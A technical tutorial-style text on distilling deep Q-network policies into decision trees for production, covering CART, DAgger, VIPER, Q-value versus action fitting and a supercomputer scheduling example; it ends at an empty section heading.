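# Distilling a deep reinforcement-learning policy into a decision tree for production use

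## Value networks, decision trees and copying one into the other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program learns in a neural network, a stack of layers that turns input numbers into output numbers using thousands or millions of adjustable weights. Such networks can play video games, schedule computing jobs, steer simulated robots and run heat pumps. They can also be too slow for small hardware, and they are hard for people to check and even harder to read. Some engineers therefore use distillation to copy a trained network's behaviour into a decision tree, then use the tree to make the live decisions. A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests that ends in an action.

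### States, actions and Q-values

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning introduces the vocabulary with a can-collecting robot. The robot checks its battery level and then searches, waits or goes home to recharge. A server with a memory leak poses much the same problem. Once a minute, a control program observes the server and either waits or restarts it. The state is what the program observes, and the actions are waiting and restarting. The reward is a number that scores the minute just past, the return is the total reward over a whole run, and a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action.

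Suppose a server is either healthy or leaking. The reward is 1 for a minute of normal service, 0 for a minute spent restarting, and −6 for a crash. Each minute, a healthy server has a 10% chance of starting to leak, and a leaking server that nobody restarts has a 10% chance of crashing, after which it comes back healthy. A deliberate restart always produces a healthy server.

For a leaking server, waiting looks better over the next minute: it earns 0.3 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6), and restarting earns nothing. Waiting is still the wrong choice, because the server will probably be leaking a minute later too. The Q-value takes this into account. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

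Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′))

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. With γ = 0.9, the server's Q-values are as follows.

| State | Action | Average reward this minute | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
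| Healthy | Wait | 1 | 9.17 |
| Healthy | Restart | 0 | 8.26 |
| Leaking | Wait | 0.3 | 7.81 |
| Leaking | Restart | 0 | 8.26 |

The best policy takes the action with the larger Q-value in each state, so it waits when the server is healthy and restarts the server when it leaks. The action gap is the difference between the best Q-value and the next best. It is 0.92 for the healthy server and 0.44 for the leaking one, so a wrong choice lowers the expected return about twice as much in the healthy state.

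On a real server, a leak has to be inferred from metrics such as memory use, queue length and error counts, which have far too many combinations for a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), replaced the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, and the policy chooses the action with the largest value. Training pushes each output towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. That side contains the network's own estimates, so the targets shift whenever the weights do, which makes training prone to instability.

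Some of the networks that engineers copy come from policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly and don't need Q-values to act. Many of these, called actor-critic methods, also train a value estimate, but they use it to guide policy updates.

### How CART grows a tree

A tree for the server might first test whether memory use exceeds 80%. If it doesn't, the tree outputs "wait"; if it does, the tree might test the queue next. Each test is a decision node, each end point is a leaf, and the depth is the number of tests on the longest path from top to bottom. A full tree roughly doubles in size with every level. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares full trees of depth 2, 3, 4 and 5, which have 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes. Trees that software grows from data are usually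 lopsided and much smaller than a full tree of the same depth. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, grew trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 decision nodes, where a full tree would have 32,767.

The usual way to grow a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the examples in one group, tries every threshold on every input, and keeps the split that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It repeats this within each group until it reaches a depth limit or the groups become too small.

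For a classification tree, whose leaves hold actions, CART commonly measures disorder with the Gini index, the sum of p(1 − p) over the actions, where p is an action's share of the group. Ten logged minutes, six labelled "wait" and four "restart", have a Gini index of 0.48. If a split at 80% memory puts five "wait" minutes on one side, and one "wait" and four "restart" on the other, the two sides score 0 and 0.32, which average to 0.16. If the best split on queue length only lowers the index to 0.40, CART splits on memory.

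A regression tree has numbers in its leaves. CART picks the split that most reduces the squared distance between the examples' values and their group's mean, and each leaf outputs that mean. *Decision Trees*, the guide to scikit-learn's widely used implementation, explains that a leaf can hold several numbers at once. This suits a DQN well because a single leaf can store the Q-values for both "wait" and "restart", and the policy still takes the action with the larger value. However, squared error treats all differences in Q-value alike, including those that don't change the chosen action.

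CART is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a split. Finding the best tree is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in general, and practical software looks for a good tree instead. A tree that grows too large fits noise in its data. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, credits CART with a better remedy than stopping early, which is to grow a tree that is too large and then prune it to the size with the lowest estimated error on held-out examples. In practice, pruning minimises the tree's error plus a penalty α for every leaf, so a larger α gives a smaller tree. Pruning a policy is a little dangerous, because a branch that few examples reach may be the one that prevents a crash. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) therefore measures the policy's performance at each pruning step.

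Single trees have two other weaknesses that matter for control. A small change in the data can produce a quite different tree, and the output is a step function that extrapolates badly beyond the examples. An ensemble reduces the instability by combining several trees. Some ensembles take a vote, while gradient boosting adds the trees' outputs together and fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones. Ensembles are harder to interpret, because a person has to follow each decision through every tree and combine the results.

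### From teacher to student

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) describes distillation as transferring learned behaviour from one model to another. It traces the teacher-and-student arrangement to a 2006 paper by Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, who trained small models on data labelled by large ensembles. For the server, the teacher is the trained DQN. An engineer runs it in a simulator and logs, for each minute, its observations and either the action it picks or its Q-values. CART then fits the student, a decision tree, to this log.

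Copying a trained network into a tree turns a reinforcement-learning problem into a supervised one. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, distinguishes reinforcement learning, where nobody tells the learner which action is right, from supervised learning, where a knowledgeable supervisor provides labelled examples. The trained network can act as that supervisor. It can label any number of states, and its labels stay fixed, whereas the targets in DQN training change. Good software for growing trees on supervised problems has existed for decades, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this as the attraction of the approach. However, the tree's own mistakes can lead to states that are missing from the network's log. A training loop called DAgger addresses this by having the network label the states that the tree reaches.

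Dahlin and colleagues tried the plain version, without DAgger, on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and there are three actions. Their DQN had 1,419 weights and reached the hilltop in all 100 test runs. They logged 1,500 of its runs, balanced the data so that each action appeared equally often, and used 167,085 examples to fit trees of depth 2 to 9. Trees of depth 7 and above matched or slightly beat the DQN's return.

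Later work has shown that that was an easy case. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced roughly 40,000 small students, including trees, linear formulas and compact networks. The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control problems like the car in the valley, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games.

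Engineers who want a tree may still train a network first because the standard training methods improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, which requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a tree's output does not, since moving one threshold can flip the action in a large share of states. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an earlier method for training trees directly failed even at balancing a pole on a cart. They also took up an argument from earlier work on distillation that networks perform better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If that is right, a good small tree may exist for a task even though direct training is unlikely to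 find it, and copying a trained network is a way to obtain it.

The argument for training a network first is weaker now than it was in 2018. Vos and Verwer have since trained trees of at most 16 leaves without a teacher, and these were competitive with copied trees across 17 small environments. At least for small problems, the network is now convenient but no longer necessary.

### Three reasons to serve a tree

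A served tree makes the live decisions itself. Engineers want one for three reasons, and a tree that satisfies one may not help with the others.

The most straightforward advantage of a tree is speed. The DQN for the car in the valley needs 1,344 multiplications per decision, while a tree of depth 7 needs at most seven comparisons. Nobody would notice the difference on a laptop, but it can determine whether a learned policy is usable on a cheap controller or a chip that has microseconds to respond.

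A decision tree can be checked because each leaf assigns one action to a box of states, such as memory between 80% and 100% and a queue of under 50 requests. The whole policy is then a finite list of boxes and actions, which automated proof tools handle far better than a network's weights. An engineer can prove from the tree alone that it always restarts the server above 95% memory. Proving that the server never crashes also requires equations for how memory use grows, and for many real systems nobody has them.

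Readability is the hardest of the three to define, because it can mean either following the computation behind a single action or reading through the entire policy, a distinction Kohler and colleagues make. A large tree makes the first much easier than the second. One of Farooq and Iqbal's depth-15 trees reaches any given action in at most 15 tests, but it has about 1,800 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep trees are not interpretable at all, because people cannot work through the computation themselves. Speed therefore depends mostly on depth, while readability also depends on the number of leaves. A proof tool can process trees that no person would want to read.

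An explanatory tree, unlike a served one, is an approximation for people to inspect while the network continues to make the live decisions. *ReShap* (2026) uses trees this way. It distils game-playing agents into trees and prompts an AI assistant to explain an agent's decision by tracing its path through the tree. For two of the agents, the tree was a single leaf because each agent had taken only one action throughout the hundreds of thousands of steps in the log. This is useful to know about an agent, and people can see it without knowing how to read a tree.

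The distinction matters most where the tree and the network disagree. If an explanatory tree picks a different action from the network, its explanation of that decision is wrong. A served tree chooses the action itself, so its path always accounts for the action taken, and disagreeing with the network matters only if it lowers the return or breaks a safety requirement. A proof about a tree likewise does not automatically apply to the network. Farooq and Iqbal checked their trees as stand-ins for networks that control simulated drones, so they had to run the networks separately to show that the results carried over. The measured probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

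### Return, fidelity, size and latency

Four measures serve to compare a student with its teacher. Return, averaged over many runs, shows how well the tree does the job. Fidelity is the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action:

fidelity = (held-out states where the two agree) ÷ (all held-out states)

Farooq and Iqbal, for example, report 97.9% on 20,000 held-out state–action pairs. Size is the number of decision nodes or leaves, or sometimes the policy's memory use in bytes. Decision latency is the time from receiving an observation to issuing the action. It depends heavily on the programming language and the hardware, so Kohler and colleagues rewrote all their policies as plain step-by-step Python before timing them.

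High fidelity does not guarantee a good return, as the leaking server shows. Under the best policy the server is healthy in 10 minutes out of 11, so a tree with a single leaf, "wait", has 91% fidelity on the teacher's log. But when this tree controls the server, it never restarts it during a leak, so the server spends half its time leaking and crashes about once every 20 minutes. The average reward falls from 0.91 to 0.65 a minute, and in the states that result, the tree chooses the teacher's action only half the time.

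## How a tree is fitted to a value network

The leaking server example shows two problems that can arise when an engineer copies a network into a tree. The tree can reach states that are rare in the teacher's log, and a few disagreements with the teacher can reduce return far more than you would expect from the tree's fidelity. Most fitting methods are meant to fix one or both of these problems.

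### The procedure

With a DQN as the teacher, the full procedure has six steps.

1. The engineer runs the DQN in a simulator and records each state together with the Q-values of all the actions.
2. CART fits either a classification tree to the best actions in this log or a regression tree to the Q-values.
3. The tree takes over the simulated server, and the engineer records the states it reaches.
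4. The DQN computes Q-values for these new states. It doesn't have to act in them, so this takes one pass through the network per state.
5. CART fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, typically for tens of rounds.
6. The engineer prunes the trees and keeps the one with the best return on fresh runs, which need not be the last one.

Step 3 requires an environment where a bad tree's mistakes do no harm, usually a simulator. An engineer who has only a log from a live system has to stop after step 2 and prune the tree it produced.

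### Why a tree fitted once drifts

A tree that disagrees with its teacher in only 1% of the states in the teacher's log can make far more than one mistake in a run of 100 steps. The first mistake can lead to a state that the log doesn't cover, where the tree's output is little better than a guess, and further mistakes become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a student with an error rate of ε on its teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. They also give a formula for a prediction task in which each output becomes the next input, which yields about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of 1%.

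More data of the same kind doesn't help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a track that floats in space, and fitted a linear model to the person's steering. The model kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and rarely included a recovery. In a Super Mario game, their teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The student often got stuck against an obstacle because its data had no examples of that position.

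Their remedy was DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the loop in steps 3 to 5. Each round in the kart game added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The plain copy had the same amount of data, so the improvement came from which states the data covered.

Early students can waste a lot of this data, for example by standing at the same wall for most of a run. DAgger can therefore let the teacher choose some of the actions while the student still plays poorly. In the Mario game, halving the teacher's share of the actions each round gave an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Students that acted alone from the second round onwards reached 2,980. An engineer can usually leave this option out.

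Those students were linear models, but DAgger also helps students that are much closer to trees. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) copies networks into ordered lists of if-then rules with thresholds on the inputs. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, lists fitted with DAgger beat lists fitted once at every threshold resolution, and they kept about 98% of the teacher's return of 490. On a harder landing task, the return with DAgger rose from −201 with the coarsest thresholds to 155 with the finest, compared with the teacher's 221. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the rules, which are too coarse for the fine control that a soft landing needs, so more rounds of labelling would not close it.

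DAgger also has a drawback, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. The states it adds shape the tree even if the teacher would never reach them. In a small tree, splits used for recovery leave fewer to describe normal operation. This is usually worth accepting in a production tree, which will have to recover from its own mistakes, but less so in a tree meant only to describe what the network does.

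### Accurate Q-values, wrong actions

Even with the right states in the log, CART can fit the wrong quantity. Consider a server whose only input is the length of its queue, and a teacher with these Q-values:

| Queue length | Q(wait) | Q(restart) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The teacher restarts the server only when the queue length is 6. Suppose the student is a regression tree with one split and two leaves that store average Q-values.

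Least squares splits the data after a queue length of 3. The left leaf then matches the network's values exactly. The right leaf stores 1.67 for waiting and 1.33 for restarting, and the total squared error is only 1.33. But because waiting has the larger value, the tree selects it even at a queue length of 6, where restarting is correct.

A cut after 5 gives the correct action everywhere, but its left leaf stores the values 6.8 and 5.8, which are poor estimates for all five of its states. Least-squares fitting does not select this tree because its squared error is 153.6, which is 115 times that of the selected tree.

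The Q-values here mostly measure how good a state is, which is the same whatever the server does next. Only the small difference between the two columns affects the choice. If CART fits that difference instead, a cut after 5 has an error of 0 and a cut after 3 has an error of 2.67, so CART finds the right tree. With more than two actions, the engineer can subtract the state's highest Q-value from each of its Q-values to get the advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest.

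Accurate values therefore don't guarantee correct actions, and the problem isn't confined to toy examples. Li and colleagues fitted small trees to three DQN-type teachers, either to the Q-values or just to the chosen actions. These are the average returns for trees of at most 63 nodes:

| Task | Teacher | Fitted to actions | Fitted to Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 200.0 | 190.8 | 25.9 |
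| Car in the valley | −63.2 | −95.0 | −200.0 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −102.0 | −85.1 | −500.0 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are the worst possible scores. At all six sizes tried, the trees fitted to Q-values never got the car out of the valley or raised the arm to its target height.

Fitting a tree to Q-values can work nearly as well as fitting it to actions. In a commercial fighting game, the same researchers found that a tree fitted to Q-values scored 181.8, compared with 187.7 for one fitted to actions. Fitting Q-values probably fails when the tree is small and the differences in value between actions are tiny compared with those between states.

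### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

Fitting only the actions avoids this problem but discards information about which mistakes lose the most return. Bastani and colleagues and Li and colleagues both build on a simple identity that shows how to use this information. The return that the tree loses equals the sum of the Q-value it gives up at each step, over the states that the tree itself reaches.

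The tree that always waits loses nothing while the server is healthy and 0.443 in each leaking minute. With later minutes discounted as before, a run that starts healthy contains the equivalent of 3.21 leaking minutes, so the tree's return is 3.21 × 0.443 = 1.42 below the teacher's 9.17. The same sum over the teacher's log gives only 0.37, an almost fourfold underestimate, because the teacher ends every leak within a minute.

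DAgger deals with which states go into this sum. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, also deals with how much each mistake costs. It gives every state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − (the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions)

Here V(s) is the value of the state, which for a DQN is the highest Q-value in that state. The weight is therefore the most value that one wrong action could lose. On the server, the weight equals the action gap because there are only two actions.

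VIPER runs the DAgger loop with one extra step. Before each fit, it draws a new dataset from everything collected so far, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. It then fits a tree to this dataset using unmodified CART. After the last round, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

Resampling can change the data drastically. If 99 of 100 logged states have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 50, the weights add up to 59.9. The single state then makes up about 83% of the resampled data (50 ÷ 59.9), compared with 1% of the log, and CART will almost certainly get it right. The other 99 share the remaining 17%, and some may be missing from a small sample. Software that accepts a weight for each example can give the states the same emphasis without random sampling.

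Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor example to show why the measure of a student's error matters. The teacher walks left for many steps, then makes one turn to collect a reward of T. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step except the turn, but collects nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a reward only slightly smaller than T at the other end. Counting disagreements therefore favours the first student, even though it loses more Q-value.

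The same idea changes the theoretical guarantee. The table gives the most return that a student can lose over a run of T steps.

| Method | Upper bound on lost return | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|
| Copying once | T²ε | Mistakes in the teacher's states |
| DAgger | uTε + a constant | Mistakes in the states that the students reach |
| Q-DAgger | Tε + a constant (ignoring logarithmic factors) | Those mistakes, weighted as in VIPER |

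In DAgger's bound, u is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But if a single mistake can end the run, as can happen when balancing a pole, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for copying the teacher once.

Q-DAgger's bound has no u, but the weights inside ε can be just as large, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Its main advantage is that it stays low as long as the student is right in the few states where mistakes lose a lot of reward, whereas DAgger's bound counts every mistake as if it were the worst possible one.

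Neither of the last two guarantees strictly covers decision trees. Both need a training method that reliably gets close to the best student on the data. Bastani and colleagues prove their guarantee for a convex loss, one without misleading local minima, but CART's loss isn't convex. They describe VIPER, which is Q-DAgger with CART as the training method, as a heuristic. Even for students that the theorem covers, ε is the error of the best available student, so the bound is weak if no small tree can imitate the teacher well.

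The evidence for VIPER on trees is therefore experimental. In the best-known example, VIPER produced a tree for the Atari game Pong that achieved a perfect score and was about a tenth the size of the DAgger tree with the same score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later method, MoËT, which combines several trees, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward.

VIPER also works with policy-gradient teachers, which have no Q-values. Instead, it uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. This makes sense if those probabilities reflect how much the choice of action matters. But a teacher can also assign a very high probability to one action when the choice hardly matters, and VIPER will then give that state too much weight.

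Another option, which engineers have used for job scheduling on a supercomputer, is to filter the log for critical states.

### Trees that keep the Q-values

Storing Q-values in the leaves is still useful because they show how close each decision was. A leaf that stores 8.26 for restarting and 7.81 for waiting shows a margin of 0.45, which is lost if the leaf stores only "restart". *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) uses trees of this kind to explain DQNs.

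A linear model U-tree has one tree per action, and each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a single number. Predictions can vary linearly within a leaf, so each tree needs fewer leaves. The tree grows from a stream of the teacher's data. Each batch of examples passes down to the leaves, where gradient descent adjusts the formulas. If a formula stops improving, its leaf splits at the threshold that gives the least variation in Q-values within the two sides.

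Liu and colleagues compared their trees with several others, including M5, an older method that can also put linear formulas in its leaves. For the car in the valley, the DQN's return was −126.4, and trees fitted to data from its training period gave these results:

| Tree | Leaves | Average error in Q-values | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 with linear formulas | 240 | 0.18 | −178.7 |
| M5 with constants | 780 | 0.27 | −200.0 |
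| CART | 1,772 | 0.28 | −157.2 |
| Linear model U-tree | 621 | 0.47 | −154.6 |

The U-tree had the largest error but the best return. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which covered the DQN's whole training period, including its early mistakes. M5 and CART fitted all of the data equally well, while the U-tree more closely followed the most recent examples, recorded when the DQN was playing properly. They describe this as a balance between coverage, or matching the network across many states, and optimality, or matching it in the states that matter for a good run. When they used only data from the finished DQN, the U-tree's return rose to −149.9 with 453 leaves.

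The queue example suggests a more direct remedy, which is to reward a tree for ranking the actions correctly. Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues did this in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (2020), using what they call Q-BSP trees (BSP stands for binary space partitioning). Each test in these trees compares a weighted sum of two inputs with a threshold, so it can cut the state space at an angle. Each action has its own tree, as in the U-tree. At each stage, training generates many random variants of a tree, scores them and builds on a winner.

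At first the score was regression accuracy alone. The resulting trees had very low errors, but they didn't earn high rewards. In some crucial states the competing Q-values were so close together that a tiny error reversed the choice, and a wrong choice there could end the game. The authors then added a ranking term, which compares the order of the trees' Q-values with the order of the network's. With it, the trees did well:

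| Task | Tree | Leaves | Average error in Q-values | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Linear model U-tree | 416 | 14.23 | 147.9 |
| Balancing a pole | Q-BSP | 45 | 2.22 | 200.0 |
| Car in the valley | Linear model U-tree | 453 | 0.48 | −149.9 |
| Car in the valley | Q-BSP | 68 | 0.46 | −141.7 |

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' DQN scored 194.9 on the pole task and −130.3 on the valley task. The table's comparison with U-trees is imperfect because the U-tree figures come from Liu and colleagues' paper, where the trees were fitted to a different DQN that scored only 175.5 on the pole task. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report no returns for trees trained without the ranking term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed to the improvement. A tree with 45 leaves is small, but a test such as 4x₁ + 7x₂ > 4 is harder to read than a threshold on one input.

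*On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, a 2024 follow-up study, covers pruning and the choice of teacher. Green and Sheppard trained two DQNs for each task to nearly the same return, then measured how much random noise in the Q-values each policy could tolerate before its return fell. They called the more tolerant DQN more robust.

On the pole task, both DQNs had a perfect return of 500. Trees copied from the less robust DQN scored between 15 and 19, no better than acting at random (21), while trees copied from the more robust one scored between 54 and 75. On the task of driving a car out of a valley, trees copied from the less robust DQN never got the car out, and those copied from the more robust one scored about −155. Results on the jointed-arm task were mixed.

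Choosing the trees with the lowest value error would have selected the wrong ones. In the valley, the typical error was about 140 for the trees that always failed and nearly 500 for the ones that worked. One likely reason is that noise in the Q-values changes an action only when it is larger than the action gap. This kind of robustness therefore depends largely on the teacher's gaps, and a tree copied from a teacher with wide gaps can have large value errors and still choose the right actions. Another explanation, from Green and Sheppard, is that the tree leads the server, car or pole into states where the less robust DQN had never learned a good policy. They suggest training the DQN further in those states. Unlike DAgger, this would correct the teacher as well as the student.

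Green and Sheppard found that stopping a tree's growth early made little consistent difference. They also pruned trees after growing them, removing leaves that did worse than their common ancestor on new data. This cut one pole tree from 121 leaves to 64 and its error from 3.30 to 1.20, but its return also fell, from 19.4 to 17.3. They recommend testing both the pruned and the unpruned tree before choosing, which is sensible when the pruning rule uses only Q-values.

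These results also cast some doubt on the method. Liu and colleagues' best tree for the pole-balancing task earned 84% of its teacher's return, while Green and Sheppard's best tree earned 15% of its teacher's return on a longer version of the task.

### Splitting on the cost of each action

VIPER's weight is crude when there are more than two actions. Suppose that in some state, waiting is worth 10, restarting 9.9 and switching the server off 0. The weight is 10, so VIPER treats the state as critical. CART may then use up splits on choosing between waiting and restarting, even though the wrong choice lowers the value by only 0.1.

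For each action, such as waiting, the splitting criterion of Li and colleagues adds up how much Q-value would be lost if the policy took that action in every state in a group. It labels the group with the action that has the lowest total, and CART looks for splits that reduce this loss.

In the queue example, a tree that always waits has a loss of 1, because it is wrong only at a queue length of 6. A cut after 5 reduces the loss to 0, while every other cut leaves it at 1. When no single cut improves the labels, the basic version scores all cuts the same, even if one would make a good second split possible. Li and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the losses, which is how evenly they are spread over the actions. A cut can lower the entropy, and so score better, even when the labels stay the same.

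The criterion applies the identity behind VIPER, with one approximation. The identity sums losses over the states the student visits, but Li and colleagues sum them over the states in the teacher's log. This is reasonable for a large tree that rarely strays from the teacher's path, but it can fail badly for small trees. With at most 3 nodes, a tree fitted with this criterion alone scored 17.8 on the pole task, while a tree fitted to actions scored 175.7. Li and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the teacher, which raised the 3-node tree's score to 175.7. With 7 nodes, the version with the penalty scored 194.0 and the tree fitted to actions scored 167.8.

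One of their four variants had the best return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size. This count overstates the method's advantage because the method had four chances to win against three rivals, many of the margins are small, and the authors chose the size of the penalty by looking at the returns.

A test on Pong is more persuasive. They limited trees to a size of 80, combined their splitting criterion with VIPER's resampling, and used only states from the teacher's own games. The resulting trees performed about as well as full VIPER and visited states much closer to the teacher's (a discrepancy of 0.09 against 0.34). On the same kind of data, VIPER without the DAgger loop scored −7.6, where a perfect score is 21. A better splitting rule can apparently make up for some of the states that DAgger would have added, which is useful when there is a log but no simulator.

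Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, also work from a fixed log, although their student is a linear policy and not a tree. Their training objective has two parts. One favours actions with a high advantage, and the other keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's. They derive it from a lower bound on the student's return:

student's return − teacher's return ≥ (average advantage of the student's actions) − γ ÷ (2(1 − γ)³) × (distance between the policies)²

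The bound is a reason to include both parts in the objective, but it guarantees very little in practice because it multiplies the squared distance by 495,000 when γ = 0.99.

Their experiments suggest when including the advantage helps. They gave a pendulum task 100 possible actions, many of which applied the same force. Plain copying penalises a student for choosing an equivalent action. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made it less variable. In a version of the car in the valley with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, plain copying was enough.

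In another experiment, the copied policy traded a financial instrument, and the teacher was itself an ensemble of trees. The student bought when the order book held more volume on the buyers' side than on the sellers' side, and sold short in the opposite case. This rule made money only because the simulation had no transaction costs. A decision tree could express it with one split if the engineer supplied the difference between the two volumes as an input.

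### Fidelity, value error and return

Some papers on distillation use "fidelity" for how closely the student's values match the teacher's, as well as for the share of matching actions. Dahlin and colleagues compared the two measures in 2020, using their trees for the car in the valley. The share of matching actions rose steadily as the trees got deeper. To compare values, they ran each tree and the DQN from 400 starting states and measured the difference in returns. This error rose slightly with depth, although the deeper trees were the ones that matched the DQN's overall return. They concluded that matching actions was the better predictor. This may be partly because their value error increases as much when a tree does better than the DQN as when it does worse.

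Fidelity, the share of states in which a copy picks the same action as its teacher, can also be a poor guide to how well the copy plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a simple statistical model copied from a policy-gradient teacher had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. In Road Runner, another Atari game, a tree copied from a DQN had a fidelity of only 54.7% and slightly outscored its teacher. Disagreements with the teacher matter little when several actions are about equally good, but even a few in critical states can make a copy play badly. Two of the agents in *ReShap* only ever take one action, so a tree with a single leaf has 100% fidelity on their logs, but this doesn't show how well the tree would do elsewhere.

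Return is the measurement that matters for a tree in production, but it doesn't show where a bad tree goes wrong. The average Q-value the tree loses per step does, and an engineer who has run the DAgger loop already has the data to compute it. This figure is only as reliable as the teacher's Q-values. If a DQN's Q-values were exactly right for its own policy, no student could outscore it. A tree that really does outscore its teacher, as the one in Road Runner seems to, is therefore evidence that some of those Q-values are wrong.

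## Scheduling jobs on a supercomputer: a Q-network copied into a regression tree

Supercomputer users submit jobs to a queue and state how many nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) each job needs and how long it should run. A scheduler decides which job starts next. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, trained a DQN to make that decision and copied the network into a regression tree. They say that very few learned schedulers, if any, run on production supercomputers, partly because the people who manage the machines can't understand, debug or adjust a neural network.

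Many supercomputers run jobs in order of arrival, with an added rule called EASY backfilling. Suppose the first job in the queue needs 64 nodes, and only 28 are free until 3 p.m. The scheduler reserves nodes for that job from 3 p.m., but lets a 20-node job start before it if the smaller job will finish by then.

Li, Lan and Papka judge a scheduler by average wait and average slowdown. Slowdown is a job's total time in the system divided by its running time. A 50-minute wait gives a 10-minute job a slowdown of 6 but a 10-hour job a slowdown of 1.08, so a scheduler can lower the average slowdown by running short jobs first.

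### One score per job

Unlike the DQN for the leaking server, which had one output per action, this one has a single output, the Q-value of starting a particular job. Its inputs are the number of nodes the job requests, the job's estimated running time and the share of the machine in use. The scheduler scores the 20 oldest jobs in the queue one at a time and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Restricting the choice to the oldest 20 stops newer jobs from overtaking an old one indefinitely.

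The network has three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, which gives it 801 trainable parameters. The regression tree takes the same three inputs and estimates the same Q-value, so it can replace the network without any other change to the scheduler.

All the waiting jobs share the same machine, so a split on how busy the machine is can't directly separate two of them. It can only change how the tree ranks sizes and running times further down. Least-squares fitting may still waste splits on machine load, and wasted splits probably made small trees fail in earlier experiments. The scheduling tree probably avoids the worst effects because it has only three inputs and 10 or 12 levels of splits. Jobs in the same leaf get identical scores, so the scheduler also needs a way to break ties, such as arrival order.

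### Five rounds and a filter

A tree fitted once to the DQN's decisions drifted from the DQN's behavior, as such copies tend to, so Li, Lan and Papka ran five rounds of DAgger. They trained the fifth tree on data from the DQN's run through the job log and from the runs of the four earlier trees.

DAgger tends to produce large trees, so before each fit they discarded every state with three or fewer jobs waiting. They call the remaining states critical states. They reasoned that a short queue offers little choice, and a job that isn't chosen will probably start soon anyway. They chose the threshold by testing several values on their two workloads, and advise setting it separately for each workload.

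The filter serves roughly the same purpose as VIPER's weights, but it uses only queue length, which can be misleading. Suppose two jobs each need the whole machine, one for 5 minutes and the other for 18 hours. If the long job runs first, the short one has a slowdown of 217, but the filter would discard this state because only two jobs are waiting.

Such cases seem to have mattered little in the tests. With trees of depth 10 or 12, the filter worsened scheduling performance by at most 1% on one workload and 2% on the other. It made the trees up to 34% and 48% smaller, respectively. The larger reduction was on the less busy machine, where short queues were presumably more common.

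### How well the tree scheduled

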